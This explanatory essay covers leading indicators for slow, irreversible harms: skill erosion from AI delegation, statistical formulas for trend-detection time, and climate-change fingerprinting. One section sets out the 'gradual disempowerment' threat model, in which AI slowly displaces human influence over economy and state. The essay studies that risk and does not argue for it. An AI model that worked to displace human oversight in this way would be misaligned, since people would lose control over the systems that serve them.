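# Leading indicators for slow, irreversible societal risks

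## Slow risks, irreversible harm and late evidence

Some harms to a society build up over decades, affect nearly everyone at once, and may be irreversible by the time they are obvious. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes early enough before such a harm to leave time for a response. Economists have long used leading indicators to anticipate recessions. Researchers are now looking for indicators of a newer risk, that people may lose skills and influence as they hand more of their work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI).

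Suppose a country's accountants leave one task to an AI tool for twenty years: working out how much value a company's buildings and machines lose each year, and how that affects its tax bill. In the first year, every accountant can do the calculation by hand. The tool is faster and makes fewer mistakes, clients pay less, and nothing in the firms' books gives cause for worry in year five or year fifteen. In year twenty the tool becomes unavailable, perhaps because its supplier fails. All the accountants still sign the returns, but the older ones have forgotten the method and the younger ones never learned it.

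A small version of this happened at a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees, which had used specialised software for this task for over a decade. In 2015 it switched to a general accounting system, which left the staff to calculate depreciation themselves, typically in spreadsheets. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) drew on interviews with the people involved and concluded that the accountants had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complex procedures, with what they felt was a high chance of error. The paper describes the loss as latent because nobody could observe it while the software ran. The interviews began in late 2016, after the switch, so they could not measure anyone's skill from before the software arrived.

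### Outcomes, proxies and counterfactuals

The outcome is the harm itself, in this case a profession that can no longer do its work, or check the machine's work, for itself. Nobody can measure that directly while the tool is running. A professional body could instead track a proxy, a measure that stands in for the outcome, such as the average score on a yearly exercise with the tool switched off. If the score starts to fall in year four, while plenty of people can still teach the method, it is a leading indicator. A count of wrong tax returns after the tool has gone is a lagging indicator, because it changes only with the outcome or after it. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging also depends on how long a response takes. A drop in year eighteen still comes before the outcome, but it is of little use if retraining takes a decade.

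Scores could have fallen for reasons other than the tool, such as harder tax law or fewer teaching hours at universities. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the suspected cause, which in this case means the scores the same accountants would have earned had the tool never existed. No one can observe a counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, for example by using a control group of comparable people who do not use the tool.

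Deskilling, which affected the older accountants in the example, is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as the accumulated result of many acts of delegation, each of which may be reasonable. Never-skilling, which affected the younger accountants, is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task from the start. According to the same paper, deskilling has a simple remedy in principle, restoring the practice that AI displaced. Someone who never learned the skill has no practice to restore and needs a teacher. Never-skilling is also harder to see in the data, because there is no earlier score to compare with. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account of the Finnish case, prefers the term "skill erosion" for both, partly because other scholars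 use "deskilling" for a management strategy of shifting work to cheaper, less skilled labour.

### Three obstacles to timely evidence

Slowness, universal exposure and irreversibility each make it harder to get timely evidence or to use it. The AI case may combine all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur alone.

Slowness lengthens the evidence lag, the time between the start of a harm and the date when data can show it. A small yearly change takes many years to stand out from ordinary variation. Šucha (2026), in *The silent accumulation*, compares everyday AI use with low-level exposure to lead, which regulators once considered safe but which turned out to impair children's cognition. Šucha describes several ways in which exposure might accumulate. If the effects add up, careful measurement should detect a slight trend fairly early. If they stay negligible until exposure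 passes a threshold, even good instruments will detect nothing in the early data. Nobody yet knows which pattern fits AI, and Šucha presents the effects on whole populations as speculative hypotheses, stating what would weaken each one. The comparison with lead is also imperfect, because a blood test can measure a child's exposure to lead, whereas Šucha has to propose a measure of exposure to AI, based on its frequency, duration, intensity, variety and timing in a person's life.

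A harm can be slow without presenting the other difficulties. The Finnish accountants lost their skill over a decade, but they could be compared with other accountants who still did such work largely by hand, and they were able to relearn the job.

If everyone is exposed to AI, there is no control group for measuring its effects. Exposure is still far from universal. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven, and use is very uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts adoption at over 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But unexposed groups differ from exposed ones in income, schooling and much else, so a comparison between countries mixes the effects of those differences with the effects of AI. A comparison within a single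 profession in a rich country would be fairer, but the non-users there may be few and rather unusual. AI can also affect non-users indirectly. For example, a student who never opens a chatbot may have a teacher who has redesigned the course around them.

Even when everyone is exposed, harm can be quick and temporary. If an AI company sends a faulty update to all its users, there is no unaffected group for comparison. But complaints jump within hours, and the company can restore the old version.

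Late evidence is less useful when harm is irreversible, because people can no longer use it to undo the harm. Harm passes the point of no return when people can no longer reverse it without unacceptable sacrifices. A fire that destroys the only copies of an archive's records passes that point in a night, with no slow build-up and no damage to other archives. The evidence is immediate but still too late to save the records. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that with the gravest AI risks, where recovery is impossible, humanity cannot learn from the failure and can rely only on prevention.

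A simple inequality shows how the obstacles interact. Write L for the evidence lag, A for the time a society needs to respond once it has the evidence, and N for the time from the start of the harm to the point of no return. Waiting for data on the outcome itself is safe only if

L + A < N.

In a hypothetical example, a profession that reaches its point of no return after 25 years and needs 10 years to rebuild its training must have evidence of the harm by year 15. A slow harm may still leave time to act, because the point of no return may also be far off. The lack of a control group delays usable evidence, because researchers need more data to rule out other causes. A leading indicator helps by supplying usable evidence before the outcome data can.

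### How a lost capacity becomes irreversible

Lost skill may not have a point of no return. The Finnish accountants recovered theirs, but this was in one firm, while knowledge of the method survived elsewhere. Recovery could become much harder in at least four ways, none of which requires an AI system to malfunction. Grey and Segerie make the same observation about enfeeblement, their term for people's dependence on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

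The simplest way a lost skill becomes hard to recover is that the people who could teach it retire. Experts find much of what they know how to do hard to put into words, so manuals preserve only part of it. If careers last forty years and newcomers enter at a steady rate, then twenty years after a tool is adopted, half the profession will never have worked without it, and after forty years nobody will have. The profession has then gone from deskilling to never-skilling, and a return to practice is no longer enough because nobody left ever learned the skill.

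The institutions that teach a skill may disappear before the people who have it. Schools drop the course, examiners drop the exam, and firms stop giving juniors the routine work they used to learn from. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals have less reason to invest in human ability at a task once people expect machines to take it over. Training can therefore shrink before the machines are ready. The shortage of skilled people then strengthens the case for automation.

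Going back also costs money, and a firm that goes back alone may lose customers to firms that don't. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of clinicians who use AI in cancer radiotherapy, quotes one participant's objection during a discussion of these risks: "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Every hospital or firm might want the whole field to keep its skills but be unable to afford to do so alone. A regulator could solve this within one country by requiring all of them to keep their skills, though they would still face foreign competitors.

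The last route is that people lose the ability to notice. The 2023 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that relying on the software made staff at the Finnish company complacent. They became less aware of what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and assessed its output less carefully. The researchers warn that workers and managers can both fail to acknowledge this erosion. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group attempted data science tasks. Those with AI did better at the tasks, but they were less able to answer technical questions about the new skills, worse at identifying the AI's limitations and more confident in its abilities. Because the consultants were learning something new, the result is more relevant to never-skilling than to the decay of old expertise. The better evidence on experts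 comes from aviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews research showing that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their awareness of the situation, their diagnosis of failures and their judgement of what to do next. These abilities help people notice when something has gone wrong.

*AI as Teammate* seems to contradict this. It calls deskilling the most visible of the failures it examines, because scores fall on assessments that used to show competence. The two positions are compatible because the loss is visible where people are still tested without the tool. Medical trainees are assessed regularly, unlike most mid-career accountants. An institution can stop testing people without the tool at any time, and often does so to save money.

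### The evidence dilemma and gradual disempowerment

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems gain capabilities rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm. The gaps in evidence are especially wide on human autonomy, where Bengio and colleagues find little long-term research, poor access to data on how people use AI, and no good empirical methods for detecting effects on society as a whole. Even a well-measured change in behaviour is hard to interpret, because no one can tell until later whether it is a short-term adjustment to a new tool or the start of something lasting. Irreversible harm is a reason to lean towards acting early, but not a decisive one,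 because a bad rule can also be hard to undo.

Gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, is the most far-reaching harm of this kind that researchers have proposed. Kulveit and colleagues build this hypothesis from six claims. Markets, governments and other large systems serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will. People keep these systems serving human interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken; a state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more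 effectively. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies turn economic power into political influence. Eventually, humanity can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. Rapid growth could mask the change, and people who noticed might still fail to stop it, because the state and culture they would need to defend themselves would be under the same pressure.

No one has shown that this whole chain holds, and its main premise, that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every role, is a forecast. Bengio and colleagues discuss a closely related idea, that losses of individual autonomy could add up until they cross some threshold for society, and judge it "highly speculative". Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, were in the writing group for Bengio and colleagues' report.

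### Lost skills that few people miss

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues regard skill erosion in today's offices as a serious problem, but they trace the loss of skills through new technology back to cooking with fire and the beginnings of farming, when specialisation left individuals with fewer skills but made humans more skilful as a collective. They see no problem where a technology makes a skill truly obsolete, as typing did with cursive handwriting and automatic gearboxes did with changing gear by hand. Keeping an obsolete skill alive also takes time that could be spent learning something more useful. An indicator based on mental arithmetic would probably have given repeated warnings as pocket calculators spread, yet no obvious disaster followed.

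Automation does not always erode people's skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found mixed evidence in a 2018 literature review. Several studies of auditors found that knowledge declined with long use of computerised decision aids. But a study of business planning software found no deskilling, and one of e-government work found that heavier use of IT raised the technical and even the social skills that the job demanded. One explanation is that knowledge decays mainly where a machine takes over the manual work and the worker gets no mental work in exchange. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described both gains and losses. Some used AI to pick up new skills, and one imagined that people who grow up with it may have "an entirely new book of skills". Some junior recruiters, however, had become afraid of parts of their job or felt unable to do them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue,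 and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that people might trade technical skill for better judgement if they monitor their own abilities, though this is more a hope than a finding. The best-known field evidence of deskilling through AI, a 2025 study of doctors performing colonoscopies, is disputed.

Another objection concerns which outcome to measure. A patient wants the doctor to find the tumour and does not particularly care whether the doctor could have found it alone. On this view, we should track how well doctor and machine do together. Unassisted performance, meaning how well people do a task without the AI tool they normally use, matters only as a backup in case the tool fails. A society could sensibly choose to do without that backup for a great many skills.

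Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI breaks the historical pattern. Calculators took over arithmetic but left people to understand what to calculate and why. AI systems increasingly do both, so displaced workers may find no more sophisticated task to move up to. Sceptics can point out that earlier fears of displacement gave way to new professions in services and information work. That history offers less reassurance about AI, because earlier machines could not do the new jobs.

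The disagreement is easier to resolve for any single skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues ask whether workers remain accountable for a task that they no longer understand well enough to take over when the automation fails. By that test, losing cursive handwriting is clearly not a concern, but losing fixed-asset accounting skills is, because accountants are legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare and, in extreme cases, can go to prison for misconduct.

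## How long outcome data take to show a trend

A profession or government that has decided a skill is worth keeping should work out how many years of data it would need to notice the skill's decline. This detection time is how long a real trend takes to stand out from the ordinary ups and downs in the data, called noise. Planners can estimate it before they collect most of the data. The methods come from research on the atmosphere and animal populations, but the same arithmetic applies to test scores.

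### Monthly data

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for monthly measurements. Write D for the detection time in years, σ for the noise, b for the size of the yearly trend and φ for the autocorrelation. Then

D = [3.3 × (σ / b) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3).

The noise σ is the standard deviation of the monthly values around the trend, after seasonal swings are removed. It must be in the same units as b, because only their ratio matters.

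Autocorrelation is the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. At φ = 0, an unusually high month tells us nothing about the following one. At φ = 0.5, high months tend to follow high months, and the data drift up or down for a while in a way that looks like a trend. An analyst then needs a longer record to tell a real trend from a drift. (Rising autocorrelation can also be a warning sign of an approaching collapse, but here it is only a nuisance.)

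The number 3.3 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real trend in a record of length D. Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as real when the estimate is more than twice its standard error, which corresponds to 95% confidence. If the true trend were exactly two standard errors in size, the estimate would fall short of that threshold half the time. At 3.3 standard errors, it falls short only one time in ten. Halfway to D, the chance of detection is only about one in five, so the lack of a significant decline at that stage is very weak evidence that all is well.

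A longer record contains more data, and the trend has also moved further by the end of it. The standard error of the estimated trend is therefore inversely proportional to the length of the record to the power 3/2, which is where the power of 2/3 comes from.

Weatherhead and colleagues consider a trend of 5% per decade, or 0.5% a year, with noise of 10%. Detection takes 16.3 years if the autocorrelation φ is 0 and 23.4 years if it is 0.5. (The approximate formula above gives 23.6 for the second case.) An analyst who ignored an autocorrelation of 0.5 would therefore expect to detect the trend about seven years too early. With the same noise, a trend of 1% per decade takes 47.8 years to detect if φ is 0 and 68.7 years if φ is 0.5.

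Planners rarely know φ in advance. A few years of data are enough to estimate σ fairly well, but estimating φ takes much longer. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years. If the estimate of φ came from only two years of data, the 95% interval around that figure would run from 9 to 20 years.

### Annual and less frequent data

Most data on human skills arrive once a year or less often. The adjustment for sparser data that follows is a derivation from the same statistics, not a result that Weatherhead and colleagues published. With m equally spaced measurements a year, independent noise and a record of n years, the standard error of the yearly trend is approximately

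σ × √(12 / (m × n³)).

For monthly data, m is 12, so the twelves cancel, and setting b to 3.3 standard errors gives the original formula with φ = 0. For annual data, m is 1, so the 12 remains and multiplies the detection time by its cube root, about 2.3. Measuring only every k years makes m equal to 1/k, which multiplies the detection time by a further cube root of k. *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends* (Gerrodette, 1987) has the same factor of 12 in a formula for one measurement per interval.

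The adjustment applies when each measurement is equally noisy. An annual average of twelve independent monthly readings is much less noisy than any one of them, so annual averages show a trend almost as well as the monthly data.

Suppose a profession tests a sample of its members every year without their AI tools. The average score varies by about 1 point from year to year for unrelated reasons, the true decline is 0.3 points a year, and φ is 0. Monthly tests with the same noise would take 4.9 years to show the decline. Annual tests would take 2.3 times as long, or about 11 years. Tests every four years, the interval the OECD has chosen for PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, would take about 18 years. By then the average score would have fallen by more than 5 points.

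The 18-year figure is optimistic because it rests on only five rounds of testing and the formula treats the noise as known. Analysts would have to estimate the noise from the scatter of the same few points they use to estimate the trend. Gerrodette (1991), in *Models for Power of Detecting Trends*, explains that they should then use the t distribution, which makes significance harder to reach when data are few. On that basis, five rounds give roughly a 70% chance of detecting the decline. The profession would need a sixth round, 20 years after the first, to get above 90%. The figure for annual testing barely changes because it already rests on about twelve results.

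Testing less often saves money, but more change happens before the trend is detected. In Gerrodette's 1987 example, biologists count a population of Californian sea otters from the air as it grows by 5% a year. With annual surveys, they detect the growth after eight surveys over seven years, when the population has risen by 41%. With a survey every four years, they need only four surveys, but these take twelve years, and the population has risen by 80% by then. If a species or a skill is declining instead, the additional loss could be the part that matters.

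Real records give similar figures. In *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, White (2019) cut 822 long records of animal populations into shorter stretches to find how long a stretch had to be to show a significant trend 80% of the time. The average was 15.9 years, and 72% of the populations needed at least ten years. The required length varied so much between populations that White advises against fixed rules of thumb such as "ten years or three generations".

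### Changes of instrument

Long records seldom come from a single unchanged instrument. Laboratories replace sensors, and examiners rewrite tests or move them from paper to computer. Such a change can shift all later readings by an unknown amount, which analysts have to estimate along with the trend. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, this can add 50% or more to the detection time. The delay is longest when the change comes halfway through the record, which multiplies the detection time by the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. Giving an annual test only every four years would delay detection by the same factor.

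Ignoring the shift is worse, because it biases the trend. If a redesign made the hypothetical skills test one point easier halfway through a ten-year record, analysts who overlooked it would miss half of the true decline. Weatherhead and colleagues show a similar problem in measurements of ultraviolet radiation at Albuquerque between 1978 and 1990. A simple analysis gives a clearly significant fall of about 0.85% a year, but allowing for a sudden drop of about 9% in September 1986 gives a slight rise that is indistinguishable from zero.

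Running the old and new instruments side by side for a time lets analysts measure the shift directly. For a ten-year record with φ = 0.5 and a change of instrument halfway through, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that the standard error of the trend is 1.8 times what it would be without the change. Good comparison data reduce this to 1.2 times. An examining body could do the same by giving both versions of a test to the same group of people.

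### The planning rule

An estimate of the detection time can stand in for the evidence lag L in the earlier inequality, L + A < N, where A is the response time and N the time to the point of no return. The planning rule is then

D + A < N.

The time outcome data take to show a trend is only the minimum evidence lag. The full lag also includes any years before measurement began and the time needed to publish results. Researchers also can't identify the cause from a trend alone. They need further evidence, such as a fingerprint, which is a pattern across places or groups that one cause should produce and rival causes should not.

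Suppose the average score falls by 0.3 points a year and the profession passes its point of no return after a fall of 7.5 points, which takes 25 years. Suppose also that rebuilding its training takes 10 years. Annual testing satisfies the rule, because it takes 11 years to show the trend and rebuilding would finish in year 21. Testing every four years takes 18 years to show the trend, so rebuilding would finish in year 28, which is too late. Annual testing also fails if it begins five years after the decline did, because rebuilding would finish in year 26.

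A faster decline is easier to detect but can be more dangerous because it leaves less time to respond. At 0.6 points a year, annual tests reveal the trend in about 7 years, but the profession reaches its point of no return after 12.5, which is too soon to complete a ten-year response. At 0.15 points a year, detection takes 18 years, but the point of no return comes after 50, which leaves enough time. Under this rule, a slow, steady loss is easier to respond to in time, provided that somebody keeps measuring long enough to detect it.

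The time a response takes to work matters as much as the statistics. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, modelled a fishery at risk of an abrupt and lasting change. Managers could still avert the change once it was under way if the cause was angling, which they can cut quickly, but they had to act well beforehand if the cause was shoreline building, which they can reverse only gradually. Rebuilding a profession's training is also gradual, like restoring a shoreline. If no realistic programme of measurement satisfies the rule, waiting for a significant trend is a mistake, and White suggests that managers fall back on precaution.

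### Ways to shorten detection

The table below applies the formula and the derived adjustment to the hypothetical skills test. The last column gives the number of years from detection to the point of no return in year 25.

| Version of the test | Years to detect | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| Annual, as described above | 11 | 14 |
| Every four years | 18 | 7 |
| Annual, with a redesign halfway through | 18 | 7 |
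| Annual, with φ = 0.5 | 16 | 9 |
| Annual, with half the noise | 7 | 18 |
| Annual, using a measure that falls twice as fast | 7 | 18 |
| Monthly, with the same noise in each test | 5 | 20 |

Halving the noise cuts the detection time by 37%. Repeated or larger samples can reduce it. In the sea otter example, a second flight each year raises the chance of detecting 10% annual growth over a five-year programme from 72% to 95%. But repeated counts reduce only measurement error, which Gerrodette distinguishes from real variation between years. If scores dip one year because the trainees had a poor teacher, testing more of them will only measure the dip more precisely.

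Testing four times as often helps as much as halving the noise, but only if each test adds new information. Tiao, Reinsel and colleagues (1990) found in *Effects of autocorrelation and temporal sampling schemes on estimates of trend* that the precision of trends in atmospheric data depended critically on autocorrelation between months and hardly at all on how often stations took daily readings. Going from a test every four years to an annual one is therefore likely to help much more than going from monthly to weekly tests.

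Choosing a different proxy may shorten detection time the most. *Taking the pulse of the planet* (Cheng, Trenberth and colleagues, *Eos*, 2017) compared three measures of global warming from 2004 to 2015. It estimated that a trend takes at least 27 years to show in surface temperature, 4.6 years in sea level and 3.9 years in ocean heat content, which has much smaller natural swings. Its detection rule is cruder than that of Weatherhead and colleagues and exaggerates the contrast. With equal autocorrelation, the Weatherhead formula would detect a trend in ocean heat a little under four times as fast as in surface temperature, rather than seven times. That is still a bigger improvement than most changes to a testing schedule could bring. But a faster proxy is useful only if it is a reliable guide to the outcome.

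Accepting an 80% chance of detecting a trend, rather than 90%, shortens the wait by only about a tenth.

### When decline accelerates

All these figures are for a linear decline. Weatherhead and colleagues concede that real change may never be linear, but defend the straight line as a useful approximation. The approximation is risky when a loss causes further loss, as when a shortage of skilled people leaves fewer teachers for the next generation.

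Suppose the profession still loses 7.5 points in 25 years, but the total loss grows with the square of time. After five years the average score has fallen by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 in the steady case. Annual tests now take 15 to 16 years to show a trend, and a ten-year response would finish slightly too late. The slope of the straight line is also exactly half the current rate of loss, because it includes the slow early years. Someone who extended the line from the score at detection would expect the point of no return in about 25 years, when it is less than ten years away.

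Acceleration is hard to detect in the global temperature record. Surface temperature rose by a fairly steady 0.2°C per decade from the 1970s, and several very hot years then led scientists to ask whether warming had sped up. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) found limited evidence of this in data up to 2023. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of the results (2024), a change in the warming rate in 2012 would have had to be at least 55% to be detectable by 2024, and a change of about 35% in 2010 would become detectable only around 2035. Autocorrelation causes much of the difficulty. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) estimates it at about 0.53 in this record and notes that the apparent surge is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for it.

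Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, detected acceleration sooner by reducing the noise in the temperature record. They subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation. The adjusted data showed acceleration with over 98% confidence, while the raw data, even with 2024 included, still fell short of 95%. The estimated current rate of warming still depended on the model. A smooth curve gave 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade across five datasets, while a line with a single bend around 2013 or 2014 gave 0.34 to 0.42°C and agreed better with trends over ten-year windows. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but points out that they remove natural variation imperfectly and that the significance tests don't include this uncertainty.

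Analysts of skills data could likewise fit curves and bent lines as well as a straight line, and check the planning rule against the steepest decline the data allow. That would not help if skills follow the threshold pattern Šucha describes, because the early scores would then contain no trend.

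## How climate change, ozone loss and smoking were recognised

After researchers detect a trend, they still have to find its cause. Climate scientists had no control group, because there is only one Earth and greenhouse gases spread throughout the atmosphere. They identified the cause of warming by combining a physical mechanism known in advance, an early record of carbon dioxide, reconstructions of the past and simulations of a world without human influence. Research on the ozone layer used similar evidence, but governments acted on it much sooner. Smoking was easier to study in one respect, because researchers could compare smokers with nonsmokers.

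### The mechanism, the driver and the past

Physicists established in the mid-19th century that carbon dioxide traps heat, as Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*. The suspected cause was therefore on record long before anyone had measured the warming, so climate scientists could not have invented it to fit a trend.

A mechanism is most useful when it leads to a prediction that rival explanations do not. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a simple climate model to predict that extra carbon dioxide would warm the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter Sun should warm both. Weather balloons and satellites later recorded this pattern of warming below and cooling above, which *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints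 on atmospheric temperature* describes as an important signature of human influence.

Scientists also had an early record of the suspected cause, carbon dioxide. Charles David Keeling began measuring it continuously at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. The gas mixes so thoroughly that one clean site can represent much of the planet. The yearly average at Mauna Loa rose from about 316 parts per million in 1959 to about 425 in 2024. Because the rise is large compared with the noise, it was clear within a few years, decades before anyone could show a human effect on temperature. Keeling's record could not prove that the gas was doing harm, but later researchers could use it to see how much carbon dioxide had increased and when.

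Tree rings helped to show where the extra carbon dioxide came from. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess reported that recent wood contained a smaller proportion of radioactive carbon-14 than 19th-century wood. Coal and oil are so old that their carbon-14 has decayed, and burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air and in the trees that take up carbon from it.

Scientists relied on natural archives for the period before Keeling's measurements. Air bubbles trapped in polar ice show that carbon dioxide stood at about 280 parts per million before industrialisation. The width and density of tree rings vary with the warmth of the growing season, so scientists can use them to extend the temperature record back by centuries. They need the longer record because thermometer records are too short to show how much the climate varies by itself over decades. The observations that Gabriele Hegerl and her co-workers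 used in the 1990s ran from 1854 to 1995, long enough for only four separate 30-year periods.

Longer records sometimes complicated the evidence for human-caused warming. Hegerl, Hasselmann and colleagues (1997), in *Multi-fingerprint detection and attribution analysis*, compared recent warming with a 570-year reconstruction of northern summer temperatures. The largest 30-year rise in the reconstruction came in the early 20th century, when human influence was still small. They attributed it to an extreme natural fluctuation on top of a slight greenhouse effect and possibly a brighter Sun. Someone watching only temperature in 1940 could easily have concluded, correctly, that people were warming the climate, but on the basis of a rise that was probably mostly natural.

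### Climate models as a control group

A climate model uses physical equations to calculate how air, water and heat move. In a control run, scientists hold greenhouse gases and sunlight constant and simulate centuries of climate. The simulated temperature still drifts up and down because winds and ocean currents fluctuate on their own. Scientists can cut the run into 30-year pieces and count how often a trend as large as the observed one appears by chance. In 1997, Hegerl and colleagues had four such runs, totalling about 3,300 simulated years.

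Other runs include only one suspected cause at a time, such as rising greenhouse gases, to show what pattern each should produce. Lucarini and Chekroun (2024), in *Detecting and Attributing Change in Climate and Complex Systems*, describe this as an experiment in which the models provide the counterfactual. With enough computing power, researchers can simulate the 20th century without the rise in carbon dioxide, which they cannot observe in the real atmosphere.

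A real control group, unlike a simulated one, doesn't depend on the researchers' theory. If a model understates natural variability, an ordinary fluctuation will look like a human effect. Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust detection of forced warming in the presence of potentially large climate variability*, found that the typical size of a natural 40-year trend differs between models by up to a factor of ten. The global warming of 0.76°C between 1980 and 2019 is at least five standard deviations in the models with low variability, but only about two in some of those with high variability.

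Hegerl and colleagues partly checked this in 1997 by subtracting an estimate of the greenhouse effect from the real temperature record and treating the remainder as natural noise. This noise was larger than the noise in the control runs, but recent warming still exceeded it. The check was not fully independent, because the greenhouse estimate came from a model and the remainder still included the effects of volcanoes and other outside influences.

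### Optimal fingerprinting

The physicist Klaus Hasselmann worked out how to look for the fingerprint of a particular cause in noisy data. In *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (1993), he derived the weights that make a predicted pattern stand out as clearly as possible. Averaging temperatures over the whole planet would be simpler, but it gives too much influence to regions that are much noisier than others.

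Write g for the predicted pattern, with one number for each region, and C for the covariance matrix of the noise. This matrix is a table that lists how much each region varies and how far each pair of regions varies together. The optimal fingerprint f is

f = C⁻¹g.

The next step is to project the observations onto the fingerprint, which means multiplying each region's observed change by its weight and adding up the results. This reduces a map to a single number, d:

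d = f₁ψ₁ + f₂ψ₂ + …,

where ψ₁ is the observed change in region 1, and so on. Analysts calculate the same number for many stretches of the control runs. If the real d is larger than almost all of those, natural variability is an unlikely explanation.

In a hypothetical example, the cause is expected to raise the temperature of a quiet region and a noisy region by 1 unit each. The noise is independent between the regions, with a variance of 1 in the quiet region and 4 in the noisy one. The signal-to-noise ratio is the weighted signal divided by the standard deviation of the weighted noise.

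| Weights (quiet, noisy) | Signal | Noise variance | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (plain sum) | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 1 and 0 (quiet region only) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 and ¼ (optimal) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

Plain summing is worse than leaving out the noisy region. The optimal method keeps the region but divides its signal by its variance, which gives a weight of ¼. The noise variance is then 1² × 1 + (¼)² × 4 = 1.25, and the ratio is 1.25 / √1.25 = 1.12, which is 25% better than the plain sum. This improvement would shorten the wait by about 14% under the previous section's formula for detection time.

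The weights change if the regions vary together. At a correlation of 0.5, the noisy region adds no useful information, so its weight falls to zero. At 0.8, its weight is negative because it now mainly measures the noise that both regions share. The analyst can subtract that noise from the quiet region, which raises the ratio back to 1.12.

Hasselmann also explained why researchers should specify the pattern before they look for it. Suppose there are 100 independent measurements, each with a noise variance of 1, and the true signal is three standard deviations in one particular combination of them. An analyst who knows the combination can test it alone, and noise would rarely produce a result that large. Without knowing the combination, the analyst has to test whether the 100 measurements as a whole look unusual. The sum of their squares averages 100 from noise alone and typically varies by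 about 14, so the 9 that the signal adds would probably go unnoticed.

Detection shows only that something other than natural variability is at work. Attribution, the step of assigning the change to a cause, requires a pattern for each candidate. With two candidates, analysts fit the observations as

ψ = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + noise.

The scaling factor β shows how strongly each predicted pattern appears in the real data. If its confidence interval excludes 0, the pattern is present. If the interval also includes 1, the effect is about as large as the model predicted. In *Multi-pattern fingerprint method for detection and attribution of climate change*, Hasselmann (1997) held that scientists should attribute a change to one cause only if the data are consistent with that cause and inconsistent with every other candidate considered.

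The list is a weak point, because the method cannot rule out a cause that nobody has proposed. Lucarini and Chekroun warn that leaving out an important driver can lead to a false attribution. They also note that critics have questioned the method's statistical basis and argued that it can understate uncertainty. They derive the method's equations from the physics of how systems respond to small disturbances. The derivation assumes that the effects of different drivers add up, but they also propose an extension for drivers that interact.

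Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental verification of the optimal fingerprint method in a Spin Resonance System*, tested the mathematics in a laboratory. They applied a known magnetic field to rubidium atoms to represent human influence, and a random field to represent the noise. The direction that gave the clearest signal matched the one the theory predicted. This is good evidence that the weighting works when the equations and the noise are known, but it cannot show whether climate models represent the noise correctly.

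### The first detections of human influence

Hegerl, von Storch and colleagues (1996), in *Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method*, applied the technique to surface temperatures around the world. They took the expected warming pattern from a model of the ocean and atmosphere, and estimated natural variability from control runs and past observations. They found that natural variability would produce warming like that of the 20 and 30 years up to 1994 less than 2.5% of the time. One control run, which contained a questionable extreme event, raised the figure to 5%. Optimal weighting improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 to 30% in most cases. They did not attribute the warming to greenhouse gases alone, because they did not yet know enough about the effects of the Sun, volcanoes and sulphate aerosols. These aerosols are fine particles, largely from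 burning coal and oil, that cool the surface by reflecting sunlight.

In the 1997 study, Hegerl and colleagues examined some of those rival explanations. They ran one simulation with greenhouse gases alone, two with greenhouse gases and sulphate aerosols, and two with estimated changes in the Sun. They first repeated the detection test and found that the warming from 1966 to 1995 was significant at the 97.5% level. But they could not tell the causes apart with a single fingerprint, because every cause produced general warming, which dominated the result.

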